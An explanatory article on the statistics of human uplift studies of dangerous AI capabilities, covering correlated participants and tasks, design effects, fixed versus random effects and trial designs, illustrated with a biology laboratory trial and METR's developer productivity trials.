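# Correlated participants and tasks in human uplift studies of dangerous AI capabilities

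## What an uplift study measures and why its results are not independent

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Some participants attempt a set of tasks with the AI, others attempt the same tasks without it, and researchers compare how the two groups, or arms, perform. Safety-related studies use tasks related to cyberattacks or to biological and other weapons. Developers and governments use them to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, because a model's high score on a virology exam does not show whether it would help a beginner get further in a laboratory. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of this work. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised controlled trials, which assign access to the AI at random,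 and the median study had 110 participants.

"Uplift" has several meanings. According to a survey in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer, because access to AI sometimes makes people worse at a task. Here uplift means the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, compared with a stated control such as internet access alone, and it can be negative. The control matters because the same model may improve performance a lot compared with using a textbook but very little compared with using a good search engine.

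### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran what was then the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Luca Righetti, a co-author, explains the motive in a post for METR, which evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear how much that ability would help a novice doing laboratory work.

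*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. They worked alone, without instruction, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI arm could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet-only arm, and the two arms worked in separate rooms. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. The staff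 who scored the results did not know which arm a sample came from, but participants knew which arm they were in.

The main outcome was completion of all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI arm and five in the internet arm completed all three. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Task | AI plus internet (77 people) | Internet alone (76 people) | Difference, percentage points |
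|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | +4.2 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | +13.6 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | −2.8 |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | +6.3 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | +3.8 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | −1.4 |

The P value for the core sequence was 0.759. P is the probability of a difference at least this favourable to the AI arm if AI access had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05. Cell culture came closest, at P = 0.059. Both values come from one-sided tests, meaning tests for a benefit only; a two-sided test would put cell culture at about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025), but attendance comes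 after random assignment, so the groups in that comparison may differ in ways other than AI access.

So few participants completed the whole core sequence that, as Active Site put it in a summary of the trial, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more completers in the AI arm would have raised its completion rate to 7.8%, against 6.6% in the other arm, and reversed their order. Successes on individual tasks are more common, and pooling them can help, but this requires knowing how much separate information the tasks provide.

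### The grid of participants and tasks

The trial's data form a table with 153 rows, one for each participant, and five columns, one for each task. Each of the 765 cells holds a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Statisticians call participants and tasks crossed because every participant faces every task, and participants nested in arms because each works in only one arm. The simplest formulas for uncertainty treat the 765 cells as if each came from a different person on a separate occasion.

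Skill is the most obvious reason why a participant's results on different tasks are correlated. A careful, persistent participant tends to do well on all the tasks, and one who drops out early is scored as failing every unfinished task. If success at one core task were unrelated to success at another, multiplying the success rates within each arm would predict between two and three completers of the full sequence in the entire trial. Nine participants completed it. Part of the excess arises because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, but accounting for that rule raises the prediction only to about four. These numbers are small, but Hong and colleagues also found that statistical models with a term for each participant predicted the outcomes much better than models without one.

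Results in the same column also share the difficulty of the task. Across both arms, 122 of 153 people succeeded at micropipetting and 13 at RNA quantification, so a cell's column strongly predicts its contents. Difficulty does little harm to the comparison between arms because both arms faced the same five tasks and its effect cancels, but variation in how much the AI helps on each task may not cancel. The observed differences between arms run from +13.6 points in cell culture to −2.8 in molecular cloning. Chance could account for much of that spread, but any real variation makes the average depend on which tasks the researchers picked.

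The way a study is organised can also link cells, for example when participants work in teams. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) describes an earlier experiment in which the research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to work with or without a language model. People in a team share ideas and mistakes and hand in joint work, so that experiment had at most 15 independent units, however many people took part.

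Graders are another source of dependence. In Gupta and colleagues' own study, panels of experts scored written plans without knowing which group had produced them. A strict grader lowers every score they give. If each grader marks the same share of both arms, strictness cancels out much as task difficulty does. Otherwise, it can look like uplift or hide it. Active Site largely avoided the problem by judging samples against measured thresholds.

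The AI is a source of correlation that the control arm lacks. Everyone in Active Site's AI arm consulted the same few models, and those models often gave wrong answers about molecular cloning. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than internet users did, but requested the correct materials at similar rates. When one system repeats an error to dozens of people, their failures are not independent, and recruiting more people to use the same system does not average the error away. The model's quirks are part of the effect under study if the study is about one particular model, but for a claim about frontier AI in general, the effective sample is far smaller than the 77 people who used a handful of models. The models also changed during the trial, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before it ended. Paskov and colleagues point out that an update that reaches all users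 at once can leave the comparison between arms valid, though the study then measures the effect of a changing system.

They also warn of spillovers, where participants pass on what they have learned from the AI, and of contamination, where people in the control arm use the AI themselves. Both make the arms more alike and shrink the apparent effect. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet arm admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

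### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation is the usual measure of how similar outcomes are within a group, such as all the outcomes from one participant, task or team. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes*, a study of patients grouped by clinic, writes it as b / (b + w), where b is the variance between groups and w is the variance within them. If outcomes are grouped by participant, a value of 0 means that a person's result on one task doesn't help predict their results on others, and a value of 1 means that it predicts them exactly.

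Its effect on precision takes a few lines to derive. Suppose each participant contributes k outcomes, each with variance V, and any two outcomes from one person have correlation r. The variance of their sum is kV from the outcomes themselves plus k(k − 1)rV from the pairs. Dividing by k squared gives the variance of that person's average:

(V / k) × [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With independent outcomes, it would be V / k. The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an estimate.

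In the Active Site grid k is 5, and 153 people × 5 tasks make 765 outcomes. At a correlation of 0.4 the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the 765 outcomes give as much information as about 294 independent ones. The 0.4 is illustrative. Hong and colleagues assumed that value for two of the tasks when they planned the trial's size, and did not measure it. At a correlation of 0.1 the number of independent outcomes would be 546, and at 1 it would be 153, one for each person. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes this limit, where everyone in a group is identical and measuring more than one of them gains nothing.

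Small correlations can also make a study much less precise when the groups are large. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example in which a correlation of 0.05 within classes of 20 produces a design effect of 1.95, almost doubling the sample a trial needs. A small correlation among one grader's marks can have a similar effect if that grader marks hundreds of answers, all from one arm.

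In the table of results, the success rate averaged over the five tasks was 39.0% in the AI arm and 33.9% in the internet arm, a difference of 5.0 points. An analyst who compared the arms task by task but treated all 765 outcomes as independent would get a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.4 to 10.5 points. A one-sided test of the kind the trial used would give a P of about 0.035, and the analyst would report significant uplift. A design effect of 2.6 widens the interval to between −3.8 and 13.8 points and raises P to about 0.13.

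Taking more measurements per participant makes it more tempting to treat the results as independent. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that uplift is too poorly defined for a single measure of success, and that a study should record several well-defined measurements along the way. This approach has clear merit when hardly anyone finishes, but every checkpoint adds another outcome from the same person. Hong and colleagues report that the AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. These steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already passed the first five. If they were 22 independent coin tosses, a result this lopsided would occur about five times in a million. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people advance at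 between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the coin-toss calculation implies.

In the designs discussed so far, each person works in only one arm, and ignoring correlation makes intervals too narrow. When each person works in both arms, ignoring it can make them too wide. Gupta and colleagues had one group write plans without the model on one day and revise them with it on another, while two other groups each worked in a single condition. In the first group, a person's general ability affects both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes it. If the two scores have correlation r, the variance of their difference is 1 − r times what it would be for two unrelated people, or 0.6 times when r is 0.4. At that correlation, an analyst who ignores the pairing gets an interval about 29% too wide and may miss an effect that a paired analysis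 would detect. Pairing reduces the variance less if people differ in how much the AI helps them, because subtraction does not remove that variation.

### Participants as readers, tasks as cases

Radiology researchers have worked with this kind of grid for decades. To find out whether a new imaging method helps doctors detect disease, they ask several radiologists (the readers) to interpret images from the same set of patients (the cases) with both the old method and the new one. Outcomes are correlated within each reader, because good readers do well on most cases, and within each case, because most readers spot an obvious tumour. These are called multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies, and there are well-developed methods for analysing them.

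Participants in an uplift study correspond to readers in a radiology study, tasks to cases, and AI access to the imaging method. A reading takes minutes, so a radiology study can have few readers and many cases. A laboratory task can take weeks, which is why the Active Site study had 153 participants and only five tasks. Radiologists can also interpret the same images twice, some weeks apart, but someone who has learned to culture cells with an AI's help cannot start over and learn it without the AI.

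### Power, null results and the two kinds of error

An uplift study can find an effect that does not exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). The significance threshold sets the false positive rate, so a test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of studies where the AI makes no difference. Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant result if an effect of a stated size exists, so the risk of a false negative is one minus the power. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

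A study's false-positive rate and power are both miscalculated if the analyst has the correlation wrong. With a design effect of 2.6 and participants who each work in one arm, a nominal 5% test that treats the outcomes as independent gives a false positive about 22% of the time. If the planners assumed independence when they chose the sample size, but the analyst accounts for the correlation, a study planned for 80% power has about 41%.

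A null result, meaning one that is not statistically significant, is not in itself evidence of no effect, because a study with low power will usually produce one whether or not the AI helps. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore object to reports that state only "no significant difference". They want equivalence tests, in which researchers name in advance the largest effect they would regard as harmless and then check whether the data exclude anything larger.

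Researchers disagree about whether false negatives or false positives need more protection. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field a false negative is worse than a false positive, since it could clear a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe, and they ask for at least 95% power at the usual 5% threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets the threshold for new claims about AI's effects at 0.005, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. At a fixed sample size, that stricter threshold cuts 80% power to about 50%. Vaccaro and colleagues have the stronger argument when a null result would count as grounds for releasing a model, though a strict threshold makes sense for a headline claim that uplift has been found. Compared with a conventional study with 80% power at the 5% threshold, raising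 power to 95% or lowering the threshold to 0.005 takes roughly 1.7 times as many participants, and doing both takes about 2.5 times as many.

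## Deciding which people and tasks the result should speak for

The right width for a confidence interval depends on what the researchers want to conclude. Data from 153 people in Boston doing five laboratory tasks may be enough to estimate fairly precisely how much AI helped those people with those tasks, but they support only a much less precise estimate of how much AI helps novices in general with biology tasks in general.

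Statisticians call a factor, such as participants or tasks, fixed if the conclusion covers only the participants or tasks in the study, and random if they represent a larger population. Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* offers a practical test. A factor is random if another team could repeat the study with different people or tasks without changing the research question, and fixed if the change would make it a different study. Active Site could have recruited another 153 novices and asked the same question, so its participants are random. Swapping the AI for a textbook would have changed the question, so AI access is fixed. Tasks are harder to classify. Replacing molecular cloning with protein purification wouldn't change the question in a study of laboratory work in general, but it would in a study of whether novices can make a virus.

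### Clark's argument about words

In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), the Stanford psychologist Herbert H. Clark described this problem with words in place of tasks. Suppose researchers want to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs. They pick 20 nouns and 20 verbs, time 50 people reading all 40, and find that nearly everyone reads the nouns faster.

Words differ in length, familiarity and other ways, so a set of 20 nouns and a set of 20 verbs would rarely have the same average reading time, even if nouns and verbs in general did. All 50 people read the same words, so an accidental gap between the two sets appears in everyone's results. The usual test compares the gap with the variation between people. The gap is large by that measure because it is real for these words, and recruiting more people only makes the result more significant. Yet another draw of 20 nouns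 and 20 verbs might reverse it. The study has therefore shown only that people read these nouns faster than these verbs. A test of whether people read nouns faster in general must allow for variation between words as well as between people.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true effect and found that tests allowing for only one kind of variation can, in extreme cases, give false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Westfall, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging studies in which responses varied moderately between stimuli. Allowing for that variation cut the ratio of the effect to its uncertainty by 17% on average when 16 people saw 64 stimuli, and by 67% when 64 people saw 16. Ignoring variation between stimuli distorts results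 most when a study has many people and few items, and Active Site's trial had about 30 participants per task.

### When both arms attempt the same tasks

Unlike in the noun example, both arms of an uplift study can attempt the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that many language experiments share this advantage. If researchers match the items across conditions, or rotate them so that each item appears equally often in every condition, the ordinary test across participants is correct and a separate test across items is unnecessary. They also reject the practice of running one test across participants and another across items, then claiming a general result if both are significant. This practice had spread since Clark's paper, although Clark had not recommended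 it, and neither test allows for both kinds of variation at once.

This reply only partly settles the matter for uplift studies, because the task-specific effect variance, meaning how much the true effect of AI access differs from task to task, need not cancel. If AI helped nobody with any task, that variance would be zero and the participant test would have the right false-positive rate. A significant benefit is therefore decent evidence that AI helped with something. It does not establish that AI helps on average across tasks of that kind, because a different five tasks might have included more on which it is useless or misleading. *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses a version of this problem in which only some of the items show the effect.

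Yarkoni extends Clark's reasoning to anything researchers generalise over without varying, such as the site, the instructions or the experimenter. One of his examples is a replication of the finding that describing a criminal's face makes people worse at recognising it later. More than 2,000 people at 31 sites took part, and all watched the same video. Researchers can't estimate how much the effect varies between videos from a single video, so Yarkoni assumed a value and reran the analysis. Even a variance smaller than the one between sites widened the interval for the effect enough to include zero.

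A published reply, *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), objects that nobody can define the full set of ways a study might have tested an idea. The objection has some force here, since no list exists of all the tasks that make up "biology". But the effect may still differ between those tasks, and an analysis that leaves out task variation assumes that it is the same for all of them.

### Biology in general or five exercises

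The argument for treating tasks as random is that policy claims are general. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know about "biology" or "cyber offence" as a whole, and the tasks matter only as examples. In Active Site's virus production task, participants made adeno-associated virus carrying the gene for a fluorescent protein, but hardly anyone's view of the risk depends on that particular product.

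Researchers usually choose tasks deliberately instead of sampling them. A threat model (an account of who might cause harm and how) may name a few steps that an attacker has to complete. The relevant question is then how much AI helps with those steps, not how much it helps with biology tasks in general. An average over tasks can also mislead when an attacker needs every step, because a lot of help with one step does not make up for failure at another.

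There is also the practical objection that five tasks are too few to show how much the effect varies between tasks. Even if the effects follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from five values has a 95% interval running from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. In Active Site's results, the five differences between arms have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce. The data are compatible with anything from no real variation between tasks to quite a lot.

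It is useful here to assume a value, as Yarkoni does, for how much the true effect varies between tasks. With the tasks treated as fixed and the illustrative design effect of 2.6, the interval for the average difference was −3.8 to 13.8 points. It would widen to −4.8 to 14.8 if the standard deviation between tasks were 5 points, and to −7.4 to 17.4 if it were 10.

Hong and colleagues attempted the more general claim in an analysis they added after the trial. Their model estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42 on a "typical" task in reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its genetic sequence. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and they conclude that average effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely. I would be careful with that upper limit, because the model had only five tasks from which to estimate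 how tasks differ, so its starting assumptions matter a good deal. The estimate also doesn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

As a compromise, an uplift study could treat the steps in a threat model as fixed and the exercises within each step as random. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) took this approach in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, which studied the marking of a Chinese exam with two types of writing task, telling a story from pictures and answering an email. They treated the task types as fixed because every version of the exam includes both, and the prompts as random because other prompts would have worked just as well. An uplift study with this design would need at least two exercises per step, whereas Active Site had one.

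### One set of scores and three intervals

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Six people attempt four tasks. Each task has two equally hard versions, and each person does one with AI and the other without. Each entry is one person's score on one task with AI minus their score without it, on a 100-point scale.

| Person | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
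| A | 28 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 19 | 18 | 13 | 6 | 14 |
| C | 22 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| D | 17 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 19 | 6 | 6 | −7 | 6 |
| F | 9 | 10 | 3 | −6 | 4 |
| Average | 19 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Widening the conclusion to cover more people and tasks leaves the best estimate of the average gain at 10 points but makes it more uncertain.

| Question: how much does AI help... | What could have come out differently | 95% interval |
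|---|---|---|
| these people on these tasks? | Luck on the day | 8.5 to 11.5 |
| new people on these tasks? | Luck, and which people took part | 5.2 to 14.8 |
| new people on new tasks? | Luck, which people took part, and which tasks the researchers picked | −2.0 to 22.0 |

If the claim covers only these people on these tasks, the only uncertainty is whether they would get the same scores if they tried again. The calculation estimates this uncertainty from the variation left after accounting for each person's average and each task's average, and it is small. Extending the claim to new people adds the differences between people, whose averages run from 4 to 16. Extending it to new tasks as well adds the differences between tasks, whose averages run from 0 to 19, and the interval then includes zero. Task variation contributes about four-fifths of the variance behind this widest interval, so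 recruiting more people would not narrow it much.

Each of the three intervals is correct for a different question. The mistake Clark described is to calculate the interval for new people on these tasks and then write that AI helps people with biology in general.

### Novices, experts and teams

Analysts nearly always treat participants as random effects, since policy does not depend on the particular individuals who signed up, but they still have to say which population the participants represent. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable without making the participants a random sample of any population. Active Site recruited adults around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They had to be free for all eight weeks, and half came from biological fields, so the study's "novices" were closer to science students on summer break than to typical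 members of the public.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* says that a truly representative sample is probably impossible and expects most studies to use college students. Some organisations may instead use their own employees or restrict a study to people with security clearance, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk. AI company staff may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and people with clearance may know more about the subject. The standard also notes that participants who already know each other may help each other, which makes their results correlated as well as biased.

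Whether novices are the right population to study is disputed. Untrained people vastly outnumber trained biologists, so a small chance of success for each could add up to a large risk. But trained people need less help and can spot a model's mistakes, so a model may become dangerous in their hands first. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees. A null result in novices is therefore only weak evidence that a model wouldn't help experts. Averaging over a mix of the two groups doesn't solve the problem, because few threat models involve such a mix. For example, a 2024 OpenAI trial, which Gupta and colleagues list among earlier work, had 50 experts and 50 students, so a single average over its sample would describe a population that is half experts.

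If the threat model is a group, the population consists of teams. A result for people working alone does not carry over to teams, whose members can divide the work and correct each other.

### Averages and the most capable participants

Even if a study samples the right population, the average effect may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose AI makes no difference for 95% of novices but raises the chance of completing a dangerous sequence from 40% to 80% for the most capable 5%. The overall completion rate rises by two percentage points. An arm of 77 people would include about four of these capable participants, and AI access would lead to one or two extra completions among them. A trial of that size would very probably produce a null result, even though AI had doubled the success rate of the people most likely to cause harm.

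Hong and colleagues checked whether the benefit in cell culture depended on nonverbal reasoning or prior experience with biology or AI, and found no clear sign that it did. This is weak evidence that the benefit is uniform. The difference in effect between two halves of a sample has a standard error about twice that of the overall effect, so detecting it takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, and the trial was already too small for its main question. Participants also varied greatly in how they used the AI. Some hardly used it, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, but an average over everyone offered access still doesn't estimate what a skilled and determined user could do. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case.

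A study concerned with capable people should recruit them, for example by requiring participants to pass a test before random assignment. It can also report the share of participants in each arm who score above a threshold fixed in advance. Comparing the best performer in each arm is unreliable because the result depends on one person per arm, and the best score tends to rise with the number of participants.

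### A rule for choosing, and the wording that follows

It is safest to write the conclusion first, as a decision-maker would read it, and then apply Yarkoni's test to the people and tasks it mentions. They should be treated as random if others would have served equally well, and as fixed if the conclusion names them specifically. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state the population, task, organisational setting and AI implementation that their findings cover, and most of this can go in the sentence that states the conclusion.

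When a conclusion requires treating tasks as random but the study has only a few, researchers can limit the conclusion to the tasks they used, or keep it general and show how the interval changes under several assumed values for the variance of the effect across tasks. A narrow interval that ignores this variance does not support a general conclusion.

| Participants | Tasks | Wording that the analysis supports |
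|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | "AI access improved these participants' scores on these tasks." |
| Fixed | Random | "AI access improves this red team's performance on tasks like these." |
| Random | Fixed | "AI access improves performance on these five tasks among people like those we recruited." |
| Random | Random within fixed steps | "AI access improves novices' performance on the steps named in the threat model." |
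| Random | Random | "AI access improves novices' performance on laboratory tasks of the kind we sampled." |

The same limits apply to null results. If a study treats its five tasks as fixed, a finding of no significant difference applies only to those five and doesn't show that the model provides no uplift in biology.

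## Deciding who does which task under which condition

Once researchers have settled which people and tasks their conclusion should cover, they decide who attempts which task and who has AI access while doing it. This allocation determines which differences cancel when researchers compare the arms, and it can change the number of people a study needs by a factor of more than three.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) classifies the possible designs for psychology experiments. Four kinds are relevant to uplift studies.

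| Design | Who does what | What cancels | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm each | Everyone does every task, either always with AI or always without it | Task difficulty | Chance differences in ability between the two groups remain |
| Both arms, counterbalanced | One group does half the tasks with AI and half without; a second group has the halves swapped | Task difficulty and each person's general ability | What people learn from the AI carries over |
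| Fully crossed | Everyone does every task twice, once with AI and once without | The same, plus each person's knack for particular tasks | People remember the task |
| Split-plot | Each group of participants gets its own block of tasks, with both arms in every group | Depends on the design within each group | More tasks to write and grade |

In Active Site's trial, each participant was in only one arm. Radiology studies are often fully crossed, meaning that every reader reads every scan under every condition. Leaving a gap between readings of the same scan keeps the first from influencing the second, because one scan among hundreds is easy to forget.

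### Why people can seldom repeat a task

A gap between conditions doesn't help when someone has spent three weeks getting a cloning protocol to work, or has found the flaw in a piece of software, because they already know the answer.

Counterbalancing avoids repeats, but participants can still carry a technique or habit from one task to the next. The statistical model that Judd and colleagues use assumes no such carry-over. Ordinary practice causes little bias, because its effect cancels out if it raises everyone's later scores equally and half the participants start with AI. But skills learned from the AI don't cancel out, because only the participants who started with AI bring them into their unaided tasks. Suppose AI access raises scores by 10 points, and people who have had it keep 6 of those points when they lose it. Half the participants started with AI, so the average unaided score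 rises by 3 and the study reports an effect of 7. The bias can also go the other way if people come to rely on the AI and do worse without it.

A single short session with a language model can carry over and change how people use it in the next one. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, randomly assigned 148 three-person teams to different schedules of access to a model during a 40-minute product-design exercise. In the 15-minute stage for selecting and developing ideas, teams that had used the model from the start devoted 11% of their queries to generating new ideas, compared with 29% for teams that had just received it. Both groups had the same model with the same instructions, so the earlier access caused the difference. The task was product design, though, which is very different from virology.

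Researchers could have everyone work unaided first, which keeps the AI's influence out of the control scores but counts any gain from practice as uplift. In Gupta and colleagues' study, for example, the group that revised its plans with the model could have improved partly because it had a second day. Researchers could also analyse only the first half of a counterbalanced study, before anyone has switched conditions. This avoids carry-over, but it discards half the data and leaves each participant in only one arm. Testing for carry-over and ignoring it if the test isn't significant is poor protection, because the test compares different people and so has much less power than the main comparison.

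Counterbalancing therefore suits short tasks that teach people little, such as answering separate troubleshooting questions. In a laboratory project that lasts weeks, much of what the AI might provide is learning, so assigning each participant to a single arm is usually the only sound choice.

### The precision of the two main designs

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side. For the difference between arms, it depends on four variances:

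- participant variance: how much people in the same arm differ in their average scores
- participant-by-arm variance: how much the gain from AI differs from person to person
- task-specific effect variance: the same for tasks
- residual variance: the variation left in a single score after allowing for the person, the task and the arm

With one arm each, n people per arm and m tasks, the squared standard error is:

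2 × participant variance / n + task-specific effect variance / m + 2 × residual variance / (nm)

Each arm's average depends on which n people were assigned to it by chance, and there are two arms, so the first term has a factor of 2. The second term comes from averaging the gain from AI over m tasks, and the third comes from the nm individual scores in each arm.

With N people in all, each doing half of the m tasks with AI and half without, it is:

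participant-by-arm variance / N + task-specific effect variance / m + 4 × residual variance / (Nm)

Pairing cancels out differences in general ability, so participants differ only in how much they gain. The 4 comes from each arm having Nm/2 scores.

A hypothetical study has 80 people, eight tasks and a 100-point scale. The standard deviations are 15 points for participants, 10 for the gain across people, 8 for the gain across tasks, and 20 for the residual, so the variances are 225, 100, 64 and 400.

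| Contribution to the squared standard error | One arm each (40 per arm) | Both arms (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 × 225 / 40 = 11.25 | 100 / 80 = 1.25 |
| Tasks | 64 / 8 = 8 | 64 / 8 = 8 |
| Residual | 2 × 400 / (40 × 8) = 2.5 | 4 × 400 / (80 × 8) = 2.5 |
| Total | 21.75 | 11.75 |
| Standard error, in points | 4.7 | 3.4 |

A study that assigned each participant to only one arm would need 147 people per arm, or 294 in all, to match the second column. The second column's advantage comes entirely from the first row, and would vanish only if the participant-by-arm variance were four times the participant variance. People would then differ only in how much the AI helped them, not in general ability.

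Neither design reduces the contribution from tasks. With eight tasks, the standard error can't fall below 2.8 points, however many people take part. If the conclusion covers only these eight tasks, the row for tasks doesn't apply, and the standard errors are 3.7 and 1.9 points.

A fully crossed study with the same 80 people would have a standard error of about 3.2, but each person would do twice as much work. So even if people completely forgot the tasks, repeating them would add little precision over counterbalancing.

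Anyone who takes variances from published work should check how the analyst coded the arms. Judd and colleagues code them as +1 and −1, so their variances for the effect across people or tasks are a quarter the size of those used here.

### More tasks without more work per person

In the example, the 80 people could instead form four groups of 20, each with its own eight tasks. Everyone still does eight tasks, but the study now covers 32. The contribution from tasks falls from 8 to 2 and the other two contributions stay the same, so the standard error drops to 4.0 points if each person works in one arm and to 2.4 points if each works in both. This split-plot idea produces what Judd and colleagues call a replication design, in which each group with its block of tasks is a small study of its own.

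Every block has to contain both arms, or the study would have the same flaw as Clark's comparison of nouns with verbs.

Split-plot designs provide less information about each task, since only ten people per arm attempt each one in this example. Researchers also have to write, test and grade four times as many tasks, which costs little for written questions but a lot for laboratory work. However, the design makes it practical to include two or more exercises for every step in a threat model, because no participant has to do them all.

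### METR's developer trial

The best-known trial that randomly assigned each person's tasks to conditions studied ordinary programming. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

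Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

Each developer worked in both arms, so differences in general speed largely cancel. But each task belonged to one developer and was assigned to one arm by coin flip, so differences in difficulty could only average out over the 246 tasks, and they did so imperfectly. The raw averages suggest a 34% slowdown with AI, but the developers had forecast somewhat longer times for the tasks assigned to the AI arm. Adjusting for these forecasts reduces the estimate to 19%. The developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome could not have influenced them. An uplift study that can't give the same task to both arms should likewise record a measure of difficulty before it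 randomises.

The trial covered a wide range of tasks. By contrast, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google in which 96 engineers worked on a single complex task. AI shortened the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. With only one task, averaging does not reduce the task-specific effect variance. At the value in the example above, that variance alone would put the standard error at 8 points, even with thousands of engineers. Paradis and colleagues warn against assuming that the effect applies more broadly.

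Sixteen developers is a small sample, however, and the right confidence interval depends on whether they are meant to represent a larger population. Becker and colleagues' main interval doesn't group the results by developer, partly because they didn't sample the developers at random. Grouping by developer gives a similar interval, and resampling developers and then tasks within them gives a somewhat wider one. A claim about experienced developers in general needs one of these two alternative intervals.

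Randomising task by task also relies on people switching the AI on and off as instructed. In 54 screen recordings of tasks without AI access, Becker and colleagues found three in which the developer used AI anyway. Developers chose the order of their tasks after the random assignment, so they could have saved the tasks without AI for when they were fresh, although none reported doing so. The slowdown stayed about the same after excluding up to the first eight AI tasks per developer, which suggests that initial unfamiliarity with the tools does not explain it.

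### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, using the same basic design. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable evidence of how much AI now helps. Among ten developers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among new recruits, they took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

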